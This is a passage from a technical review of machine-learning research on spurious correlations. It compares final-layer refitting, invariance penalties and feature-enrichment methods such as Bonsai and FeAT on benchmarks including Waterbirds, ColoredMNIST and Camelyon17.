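*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether methods such as GroupDRO learn better features or only a better final layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO. Refitting the final layer brought ERM to 91.1% and GroupDRO to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a refitted final layer.

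Refitting the final layer did not improve the best GroupDRO runs, so their final layers were already close to optimal. Training the whole network can therefore produce good final-layer weights, at least when the training data have group labels.

Refitting also recovered about as much of the stable feature regardless of how long the network was trained. Some group-robust methods lost worst-group accuracy late in training, but refitting largely restored it. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that networks may then shift weight to the spurious feature while still representing the stable one.

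Chen and colleagues limited ERM pretraining on ColoredMNIST to 150 epochs because longer training gave much worse results, even though they then froze the representation and fitted a new final layer with a penalty. Since they replaced ERM's final layer, it cannot explain the worse results. Damaged features or memorisation are more likely causes.

### What general pretraining contributes

Most of the networks in these experiments had learned from a large general dataset before they saw the biased one. Izmailov and colleagues measured how much this matters by training a ResNet-50 with ERM from random weights and from ImageNet weights, then refitting the final layer in both cases. The scores are worst-group accuracies in per cent, except for the chest X-rays, where they are areas under the ROC curve multiplied by 100:

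| Dataset | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 94 |
| CelebA | 86 | 88 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 28 | 44 |
| Chest X-rays | 69 | 73 |

On Waterbirds, the stable feature comes mostly from ImageNet. A pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new final layer, and ERM on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, improved only from 94.0% to 94.3% with ERM. Good results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that ERM itself learns stable features. CelebA provides better evidence, because even a network that started from random weights reached 86%.

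The choice of network also mattered. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The relation was almost perfectly linear on both, but weak on the X-rays. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed no clear difference. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the trend may not hold for the largest current ones.

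General pretraining does not always supply the stable feature. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a label-free objective that makes the representation of a whole graph informative about each of its parts. The paper proves, under assumptions about how the parts encode information, that the representation contains only spurious features when the spurious part of the graph is sufficiently larger than the stable part. On two synthetic datasets, accuracy after refitting was below 40%, well below the accuracy with ERM features.

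The ColoredMNIST networks start from random weights, so results from pretrained networks do not directly apply to them. However, Kirichenko and colleagues recovered digit shape with nearly optimal accuracy on a coloured-digit task, even from networks whose original worst-group accuracy was 0%.

### Domain-adjusted regression

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, made a similar argument for data from different environments. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments of several DomainBed datasets and froze its features. They fitted a linear classifier to those features using images from both the training and test environments, and scored it on held-out images. They called this "cheating" because a real application would not have labelled data from the test environments.

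The cheating classifier was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a network with all its layers trained on the same extended data, although the gap was about five points in a few environments. Applying the same procedure to the network before ERM fine-tuning did not reliably give good results, so ERM had improved the features here. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was finding a robust final layer.

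Their proposed solution, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), adjusts the frozen features $z$ separately in each environment and then fits a single final layer $W$:

$$\min_W\ \sum_e \mathbb E_e\big[\ell(W^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}z,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$, and $k$ is the number of classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ gives the features unit variance and removes the correlations between them. The constraint requires the average feature vector in each environment to give every class the same probability, so a shift in the average does not favour any class. In a new environment, the method uses the average of the training adjustments.

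Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under their model of how environments differ, this predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk over a set of test environments. In this set, the average features can change by any amount along directions that already vary in training, but only by a limited amount in new directions.

They compared methods for fitting the final layer on the same frozen ERM features. The accuracies are percentages averaged over each dataset's test environments. Reweighted ERM gives less weight to examples from larger environments.

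| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

IRM beat ERM in 13 of the 18 test environments. In earlier experiments that trained the whole network, IRM was 5 to 10 points worse than ERM in some DomainNet environments. This suggests that invariance methods work better on frozen features. But reweighted ERM did about as well as IRM, so the gain may come from balancing the environments rather than from the penalty. The gains are also small compared with those from labelled test data.

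DARE does not solve the ColoredMNIST problem. In the two-bit model, its squared-loss version gives weights of 0.287 on shape and 0.602 on colour, almost the same as ERM. Both inputs average zero in each environment, so the constraint has no effect. DARE also assumes that, after a suitable adjustment, the features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Colour violates this assumption because how reliably it predicts the label differs between environments, and adjusting the scale and correlation of the inputs cannot remove that difference.

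### Why a penalty may not find the same weights

Refitting the final layer on balanced data is an easier problem than invariance training. In the two-bit model, the best final layer gives colour a weight of 0.71 in the first training environment and 0.49 in the second. On balanced data, the best weight for colour is 0, so ordinary regression finds the right answer directly. Invariance training has only the two training environments. Colour is useful in both, and the only evidence against it is the difference between the two weights.

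Balanced data also require someone to identify the spurious feature and label it in at least a small sample. Environment labels are often easier to obtain, but they are less informative. For example, knowing which hospital produced an image is not enough to identify which property of the image is misleading.

The refitting data were also new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on the original training set worked much less well than refitting on held-out examples. An invariance penalty normally uses the original training set, where a network that has memorised the examples can fit every environment equally well.

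The held-out data must also pair the spurious feature with different labels. The retraining images in Lubana and colleagues' experiments had no boxes, which is probably why the models still relied on the box after final-layer retraining.

Chen and colleagues applied both refitting and invariance penalties to ERM-trained networks on WILDS. The scores are average accuracy for Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy for CivilComments and FMoW, macro F1 for iWildCam, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile for Amazon:

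| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Refitted | Data used for refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 75.7 | 71.6 | 95.1 | Training and test hospitals |
| CivilComments | 55.5 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 77.3 | Validation set |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 42.0 | Validation set |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 23.2 | Validation and test sets |
| Amazon | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 48.0 | Validation and test sets |

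On the first three datasets, the ERM features support a much better classifier than either penalty produced. The penalties closed a little over 60% of the gap between ERM and the refitted classifier on CivilComments, and none of it on FMoW.

Refitting did worse than ERM on iWildCam and Amazon, even when it used test data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may be too complex or the features too poor. They had to change the fitting procedure for these two datasets because the standard one failed to converge, so the low scores may be partly due to the fitting.

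On Camelyon17, the conclusion depends heavily on the refitting data. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalties to frozen ERM features without labelled images from the test hospital, and accuracy reached only about 70%. They concluded that the ERM representation was not rich enough, partly because the same penalties did better on a representation built to contain more features. But refitting with labelled images from that hospital reached 95.1%, which shows that a similar network can contain enough information to recognise tumours there.

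These results are compatible because logistic regression trained on labelled images from the test hospital can use any feature that separates tumours there, including one that was unhelpful in the other hospitals. There may be no way to identify that feature using data from the three training hospitals. The 95.1% is therefore a rough ceiling for a final layer on these features, not an estimate of what an invariance penalty should achieve.

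### Noise in the stable feature

Refitting can also fail with ideal data if ERM has mixed the stable feature with a less noisy spurious one. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) analysed this case in a two-layer linear network with squared loss and unlimited training data. In its model, the label equals a stable signal plus noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{st}}^2$. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. At test time, the spurious feature contains only its noise.

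ERM reduces the training error by averaging the two features. The share of the weight on the stable feature is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{st}}^2+\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2},$$

so a noisier stable feature gets less weight. Suppose that only this average reaches the final layer. Restoring the stable signal to full strength then means multiplying the average by $1/\alpha$, which also amplifies the noise from the spurious feature. Compared with the best possible predictor, the test error grows by a factor of

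$$1+\frac{\sigma_{\text{st}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}.$$

The error is 1.25 times the optimum if the stable feature has a quarter of the spurious feature's noise variance, and five times the optimum if it has four times as much. A smaller multiplier would reduce the noise but also lose part of the signal.

When the stable feature is the less noisy one, Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues gives the same factor as an upper limit after long training. For the opposite case, Theorem 2 gives a lower limit on the error, which can also grow with the noise ratio. They note that the standard Waterbirds data fall into the first, more favourable case, because the bird always determines the label but the background doesn't match the label in 5% of images.

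A further experiment used a network pretrained on ImageNet and stacked images with different amounts of noise. Compared with refitting on the pretrained features, refitting after ERM was more accurate when the stable feature was less noisy, but less accurate when it was noisier. Freezing part of the pretrained representation before supervised training preserved some of its features and improved accuracy by up to 4.5 points when the noise was large.

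The original ColoredMNIST is an unfavourable case because shape is the noisier of the two features. Yet with frozen ERM features, Chen and colleagues came within about four points of a network trained without colour, so those features must have kept most of the information about shape. This may be because their network had 256 units in each hidden layer, enough to keep shape and colour at least partly separate.

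Label noise can also make ERM more likely to settle on the spurious feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied linear classifiers with enough spare inputs to memorise every exception. Suppose that the stable feature always gives the true label, the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and noise then flips a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise

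$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more examples than one based on the stable feature. With 10,000 examples and $\gamma=0.95$, this is 500 examples without noise but only 250 with 25% noise. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so a spurious feature that needs smaller weights can win more easily when there are fewer extra examples to memorise.

Qiao and Low found that methods such as IRM and V-REx resisted this effect in synthetic data, but they found no clear evidence that these methods beat ERM on real datasets with added label noise. They conjecture that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in theory.

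### Where the network loses the stable feature

If refitting recovers only part of the lost accuracy, the rest of the loss comes from earlier layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to this loss. They divided each of four image networks into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained two copies of each network in parallel, one on clean data where the spurious feature was uninformative and the other on skewed data where it nearly always matched the label.

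They also trained hybrid networks. To measure forgetting, they took the early blocks from the skewed network and trained the later blocks on clean data. Any error above that of the fully clean network shows what the early blocks failed to preserve. To measure the encoding of the spurious feature, they took the early blocks from the clean network and trained the later blocks on skewed data. The resulting drop in error shows how much the skewed early blocks increased reliance on the spurious feature.

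The table shows the percentage of the lost accuracy that returned when only the final layer was trained on clean data. All the networks started from ImageNet weights.

| Dataset | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digit watermarks | 81 | 76 | 76 | 81 |
| Waterbirds | 69 | 67 | 67 | 80 |
| CelebA | 85 | 80 | 67 | 88 |

A clean final layer recovered most of the lost accuracy, but 12% to 33% of the drop remained. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the skew raised the error from 2.1% to 18.2%, and about five points of that increase came from features that the final layer could not repair. Forgetting occurred mainly in the later blocks.

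The networks encoded watermarks mostly in the early and middle blocks, and gender in CelebA mostly in the block just before the final layer. Combining a clean representation with a final layer trained on skewed data recovered almost all the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, and at least 82% of it on CelebA.

Correcting either the representation or the final layer can thus remove most of the same error. The percentages in the table are not separate shares of the error, because the final layer's reliance on a spurious feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature from the representation. An invariance penalty could act on either part, but it has to do so without the clean data that Tsoy and Konstantinov used.

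Information missing from the last hidden layer may still be present in earlier layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fitted a new classifier to selected features from all the layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A penalty applied only to a new final layer cannot use those earlier features. Training all the layers could carry them to the last hidden layer, but it could also damage the features that ERM had already made available there.

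## Building a richer set of features before the penalty is applied

If the second stage fails because ERM never learned the stable feature, supplying that feature beforehand should fix the problem. If it fails because the final layer keeps weight on the spurious feature, extra features should matter much less. Several methods add a training phase to collect features that ERM neglects, so their results help separate the two explanations.

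### Bonsai

Zhang and colleagues call their method rich feature construction, or Bonsai. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM, stopping before it overfits.
2. Split the training examples into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights to minimise the average loss in whichever group is worst. Split the data again by this network's mistakes, add the two new groups to the list, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
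4. Train one last network to imitate all the earlier ones (distillation). It has a single representation and a separate linear classifier for each network it imitates, so the representation must hold the features of all of them.

The reason for the third step is that the existing features limit how low the worst-group loss can go when only the final layer is trained. If a network that can learn new features achieves a lower worst-group loss, it must have learned something useful that the old features lacked.

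In the two-bit model, the first network predicts from colour, so the split separates images with helpful colours from images with misleading ones. Any weight on colour lowers the loss in one group and raises it in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. The lowest worst-group loss is therefore at $(0.5,\,0)$, the stable solution, and the second round reaches it without any invariance penalty. A third round adds no further features, because when the groups are defined by both colour and shape, the predictor with the lowest worst-group loss outputs zero.

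Zhang and colleagues used two rounds on ColoredMNIST, of 50 and 500 epochs, and another 500 epochs of distillation. They then applied each penalty, either training all the layers or freezing the representation. They also built a reversed ColoredMNIST, in which shape predicts the training labels better than colour does. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Method after Bonsai | Original, all layers trainable | Original, frozen | Reversed, frozen |
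|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| V-REx | 70.3 | 69.9 | 84.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 69.8 | 70.4 | 81.9 |
| IGA | 69.4 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 69.4 | 82.6 |
| CLOvE | 67.1 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| ERM | 43.4 | 35.6 | 71.7 |

On the original task, an oracle trained without colour reached 72.1%, and all six penalties came within four points of that when they started from frozen Bonsai features. For IRMv1 and V-REx, this was at most one point better than their best ERM starts, so a missing shape feature cannot have been a large obstacle for them. IGA gained much more, rising from 50.7% to 70.0%. Some of that gain probably comes from freezing, since IGA also did 11 points better on frozen ERM features than on trainable ones in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

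The ERM row shows that good features alone are not enough. With the same frozen representation, a final layer trained without a penalty reached only 35.6%, because colour still predicts the training labels better than shape does. Even this figure may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose stopping points by test accuracy. Chen and colleagues got 11.2% from the same combination.

### What freezing shows

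A penalty that can make a classifier favour shape over colour when the representation is frozen may still damage the representation when all layers are trainable. This damage looks small in the ColoredMNIST table, but the trainable networks may have stopped training before their representations drifted. Zhang and colleagues considered stopping points only up to 24 or 48 epochs for these networks, depending on the method. With the representation frozen, they considered stopping points up to 480 epochs for most methods and 3,000 for IRMv1.

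Freezing the features also made most of the methods stable over long runs. The exception was spectral decoupling, whose penalty on large outputs still moved the final layer away from the good solution.

The damage does not come only from penalties. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, ordinary ERM lost as much as the penalties did when it could change the Bonsai representation. These are test accuracies in per cent, with hyperparameters chosen on the training hospitals:

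| Method after Bonsai | Two rounds, all layers trainable | Two rounds, frozen | Three rounds, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 72.9 ± 5.3 |
| IRMv1 | 71.6 ± 4.2 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 72.7 ± 5.5 |
| V-REx | 73.4 ± 3.3 | 77.9 ± 2.7 | 72.7 ± 5.4 |
| CLOvE | 74.0 ± 4.6 | 77.8 ± 2.2 | 72.8 ± 5.4 |

Choosing hyperparameters on a separate hospital raised results on frozen two-round features to between 78.6% and 79.5%, compared with about 70% for penalties on frozen ERM features. ERM did as well as the penalties on the two-round features, so the improvement came from the features rather than from enforcing invariance.

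The networks from the first and second discovery rounds scored 66.6% and 73.2% at the test hospital, both lower than the final layer that could use features from both networks. The third network scored only 61.8%, and adding its features to a representation of the same size made the result worse.

Part of the gain may come from weaker regularisation. Zhang and colleagues trained the ERM networks with a weight decay of 0.01 but used 0.000001 for distillation because they found that stronger decay destroyed some of the features. When they also used 0.01 for distillation, ERM on the frozen features fell to 75.2%. The standard deviation over five runs was 7.8 points, so this result is too noisy to distinguish from those of the frozen ERM starts.

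Frozen Bonsai features made tuning easier. Accuracy changed smoothly with the penalty weight, whereas after ERM it had changed erratically. Validation accuracy also became a better guide to test accuracy.

### Why the second-easiest feature is not always the right one

Since the second round finds shape on ColoredMNIST, one could keep only the second network and skip the distillation and the penalty. Several similar methods are based on the assumption that the easiest feature to learn is spurious, and are designed to learn the next easiest one instead. Zhang and colleagues tested one of them, PI (predict then interpolate), which reached 70.9% on the original ColoredMNIST. That is slightly better than any penalty on a frozen Bonsai representation, and PI doesn't need such a representation.

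On the reversed version, PI fell to 51.0%, while V-REx with Bonsai features reached 84.0% and even ERM reached 71.7%. The first network now learns shape, so splitting the data by its mistakes makes shape uninformative and leaves colour. In the two-bit model with Kamath and colleagues' altered numbers, the second round puts a weight of 0.55 on colour and none on shape, which gives 10% test accuracy.

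The order in which a network learns features therefore doesn't identify the stable one. Bonsai doesn't rely on this order. It keeps the features from every round so that they can be selected later using the penalty, which can compare environments.

### FeAT

Chen and colleagues object that Bonsai keeps discovery and distillation apart, so nobody can tell during a round whether the final representation will be any good. Their method, feature augmented training (FeAT), uses a single network throughout. After each round it puts the correctly classified examples into a retention set $D^r$ and the others into an augmentation set $D^a$. The next round gives the network a new final layer $w_k$ and minimises

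$$\max_{i<k} R_{D_i^a}(w_k\circ\Phi)+\rho\sum_{i<k}R_{D_i^r}(w_i\circ\Phi).$$

The first term trains the new layer on the worst of the augmentation sets. The first of these sets is the whole training set. The second term applies each old final layer $w_i$ to the examples it previously classified correctly, and it rises if the representation $\Phi$ loses the features that $w_i$ relied on. The constant $\rho$ sets how strongly the method protects old features. At the end, FeAT averages the final layers.

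The experiments use a lighter version that stores only the latest two sets and the latest old layer. Chen and colleagues reported its accuracy after each round on the original ColoredMNIST and on Kamath and colleagues' altered version, in which shape predicts the label better than color does. Retention accuracy measures how well the network still classifies the retention set.

| Round | Original: training | Original: retention | Original: test | Altered: training | Altered: retention | Altered: test |
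|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | – | 11.1 | 88.6 | – | 73.5 |
| 2 | 71.9 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 43.8 | 10.1 | 86.1 | 48.1 | 85.4 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 77.3 | 29.1 | 12.5 |

Test accuracy swings between high and low as the newest layer alternates between shape and colour, probably because the method stores only the latest split. Once that split depends on shape, colour becomes the useful feature again, and the method has no record of having already learned it.

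FeAT stops when training and retention accuracy add up to less than 130 points. This rule led to two rounds for the original task and three for the altered one. In the third round, the sum was 128.7 on the original task and 134.1 on the altered one, so a threshold a few points higher or lower would have changed one of these outcomes.

With frozen features, the penalties then gave these test accuracies in per cent:

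| Method | Original, Bonsai | Original, FeAT | Altered, Bonsai | Altered, FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.2 | 17.3 | 71.0 | 76.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| V-REx | 70.3 | 70.8 | 82.6 | 84.7 |
| IRMX | 70.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| IGA | 70.2 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| CLOvE | 65.6 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 75.1 |

On the original task, FeAT and Bonsai are nearly equal for most methods, and FeAT is worse for IGA. Compared with frozen ERM features, FeAT improved IRMv1 by 11 points but Fishr by only three. Both penalties had used the same ERM features, so information missing from those features cannot explain all of IRMv1's larger gain. A rich representation also seems to make it easier for the final layer to separate shape from colour.

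FeAT has a clearer advantage on the altered task. However, high accuracy there does not prove that IRMv1 stopped using colour, because the predictor at the additional zero of IRMv1's penalty uses both colour and shape, but its predictions always match the shape.

### Results on natural data

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on six WILDS datasets. The table shows how many points each initialization added to the final score, relative to starting from ERM. In RxRx1, which earlier sections did not cover, the task is to identify the genetic treatment applied to cells in a microscope image.

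| Dataset | Bonsai, then ERM | Bonsai, then IRMv1 | FeAT, then ERM | FeAT, then IRMv1 | FeAT, then V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | −0.3 | −2.1 | +3.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| CivilComments | +7.8 | −0.5 | +12.6 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| FMoW | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| iWildCam | +0.1 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Amazon | −2.5 | −4.9 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| RxRx1 | −6.0 | −6.8 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 |

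FeAT's gains with a penalty are mostly below two points. They are larger on Camelyon17, but the results there are also noisier. For IRMv1, the 2.3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5. The one large improvement, 12.6 points on CivilComments, came without a penalty and brought ERM to 68.1%, close to the 68.8% that IRMv1 had reached from an ordinary ERM start. Training on misclassified comments probably helps the worst group much as the penalty does, and combining the two adds little.

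Chen and colleagues did not reproduce Bonsai's advantage on Camelyon17. They used rounds of 5,000 steps, whereas ten epochs in the original experiment is about 94,500 steps. They also shortened the distillation because longer distillation led to overfitting. Their accuracies of 74.0% with ERM and 73.6% with IRMv1 are close to the original results for trainable representations, so much of the difference could be because they did not freeze the representation.

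Refitting the final layer on less biased data tests the features more directly. If ERM had missed important stable features, refitted classifiers should score much higher with the richer features. On Camelyon17, they scored 95.1% with ERM features, 95.2% with Bonsai and 95.3% with FeAT. On CivilComments, ERM and FeAT features both gave 77.3%. FeAT's largest gain was 1.6 points, on FMoW, where the standard deviations were 1.9 for ERM and 1.3 for FeAT.

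This is strong evidence that missing features are not the main obstacle on these datasets, although the Camelyon17 classifiers again used labelled images from the test hospital.

### Combining networks that differ only in their random seed

A simpler way to enrich a representation is to train the same network several times and join the learned representations. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) explains why this might help. A feature that adds nothing to the others on the training data does not lower the training loss, so the optimiser may not keep it, though it may matter when the data change. Different runs happen to keep different features, so the joined representation can include some that a single run would miss.

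In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to their concatenated features on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species. Accuracy was 37.9% with one network, 46.6% with four and 49.7% with ten. A single network with four times the width, and more parameters than all ten together, reached only 38.7%, although it did as well as the ten on ImageNet itself.

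Regularisation makes the loss of features worse. In another experiment, weight decay raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a linear classifier trained on its features from 49.7% to 29.2%. The settings that give the best ERM accuracy may therefore not give the best starting point for later training with an invariance penalty.

These experiments change the task and do not involve a penalty. The argument is also weaker on ColoredMNIST, where shape is not redundant because it predicts the label on some images where colour is wrong. Joining networks also cannot supply a feature that all of them miss. For example, every network relied on the digit in Shah and colleagues' images of a digit stacked on a vehicle.

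### Training away from directions already learned

Bonsai and FeAT also fail on the stacked images. The digit predicts the label perfectly, so the first network makes no mistakes and leaves no examples from which to learn about the vehicle. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), proposes a method that does not need mistakes.

It assumes that the main features of a trained network lie in the top singular vectors of its weight matrices, which are the input directions that each matrix amplifies most. After training a network to convergence, the method stores the top three input directions of every layer as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then trains a new network from random weights, replacing each layer's gradient by

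$$\nabla W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

The projection removes any component along the stored directions, so the new network has to solve the task without them. Each round adds three more directions per layer.

In the first rounds, swapping the digits made a small four-layer network wrong on nearly every image, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images, so the network had begun to use the vehicles even though the digit was never misleading in the training images. Flattening each weight matrix into one long vector and projecting that vector did not work, probably because two such vectors can be orthogonal and still encode the same features.

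Even so, the gain in information was modest. A linear classifier distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy using the middle layers of five networks from early rounds, and 69.3% using those of five from late rounds. Later networks also made more errors on new images.

The projection gave no clear benefit on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on small ImageNet images and tested their features on CIFAR-100:

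| Ensemble | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 29.8 |
| Projection away from earlier directions | 30.4 |
| Penalty on similarity to earlier representations | 35.7 |

The projected networks seem to have learned the same features in a different arrangement of units. The similarity penalty in the last row is unaffected by such rearrangements because it compares which images two networks represent similarly. It pushes each new network to group the images differently. On language models, no variant, including this penalty, clearly beat an ensemble trained with different seeds.

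Bonsai keeps both the correct and the incorrect examples, contrary to another criticism from Yunis, that its training set shrinks from round to round. An empty set of mistakes is a real problem, though, as Zhang and colleagues accept. They regard a first network with no errors in any training environment as having already found an invariant solution, since the data contain no evidence to the contrary.

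### Choosing features with extra information

Other methods look for additional information that could distinguish a spurious feature from a stable one. Diversification methods use unlabelled images for this. They train two classifiers that fit the labelled data but make different predictions on the unlabelled images, in the hope that one of them uses the stable feature.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the success of diversification depends on how often the spurious feature predicts the right label in the unlabelled images. D-BAT trains a second classifier to disagree with the first on all of these images, and works best when the spurious feature is always wrong there. If the feature is right half the time, the second classifier in their theoretical example reverses the spurious rule. DivDis trains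 the classifiers to make statistically independent predictions, and works best when the feature is right exactly half the time. On stacked images, moving away from the best proportion lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. On standard datasets, using the second-best architecture or pretraining lowered it by up to 20 points. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful gain.

Editing the images gives more direct information, because a method can, for example, replace a background and check whether the prediction changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) does this in rounds, each time finding the edit that changes the network's output most and retraining on edited images. This removes spurious features without having to build stable ones.

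Alavi also analyses what happens when the edits cover only some of the spurious features. Suppose the logistic two-bit model, with weights of 1.10 on shape and 1.73 on colour, also has a weight of 1.0 on a coloured border. If the colour is misleading but the border is right, the total is $1.10+1.0-1.73=0.37$ and the prediction is correct. Removing the network's reliance on the border lowers the total to $-0.63$, so the same image is misclassified. But the worst case, in which both are misleading, improves from $-1.63$ to $-0.63$. Testing only misleading colours could therefore make a useful step look harmful.

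Bad edits can undo the benefit. In a simulation with noiseless data, one edit among 1,000 examples changed the true class but kept the old label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero once the model had fitted that edit. With automatically generated edits, the method beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than it did with exact edits.

Two recent methods change the architecture or the objective instead. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains masks to switch off channels that carry spurious features, and adds a term to stop the masks from removing useful ones. Like a penalty on a frozen representation, this selects among features the network already has. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies classifiers that model the whole input for each class,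 so their training objective favours representing shape even where colour is enough to predict the label.

### The cost of extra rounds

On Camelyon17, Chen and colleagues measured training times of 56 minutes for ERM, 101 for FeAT and 215 for Bonsai. FeAT and Bonsai each used more than twice as much memory as ERM. On CivilComments, training took 24, 28 and 58 hours, respectively. Joining separately trained networks multiplies training time by the number of networks and makes the final model larger unless a distillation step follows.

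More rounds do not always help, as the third round of Bonsai on Camelyon17 showed, and the right number is hard to know without test data. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance and chose the length of each ColoredMNIST round by accuracy on held-out training data. However, a spurious feature can predict the labels in that data as well as a stable one.

Some features may not appear in any round. Bonsai and FeAT need examples that the earlier features misclassify, but with 25% label noise, many of those examples are mislabelled. The projection method doesn't need misclassified examples, but it has worked only on a small network.
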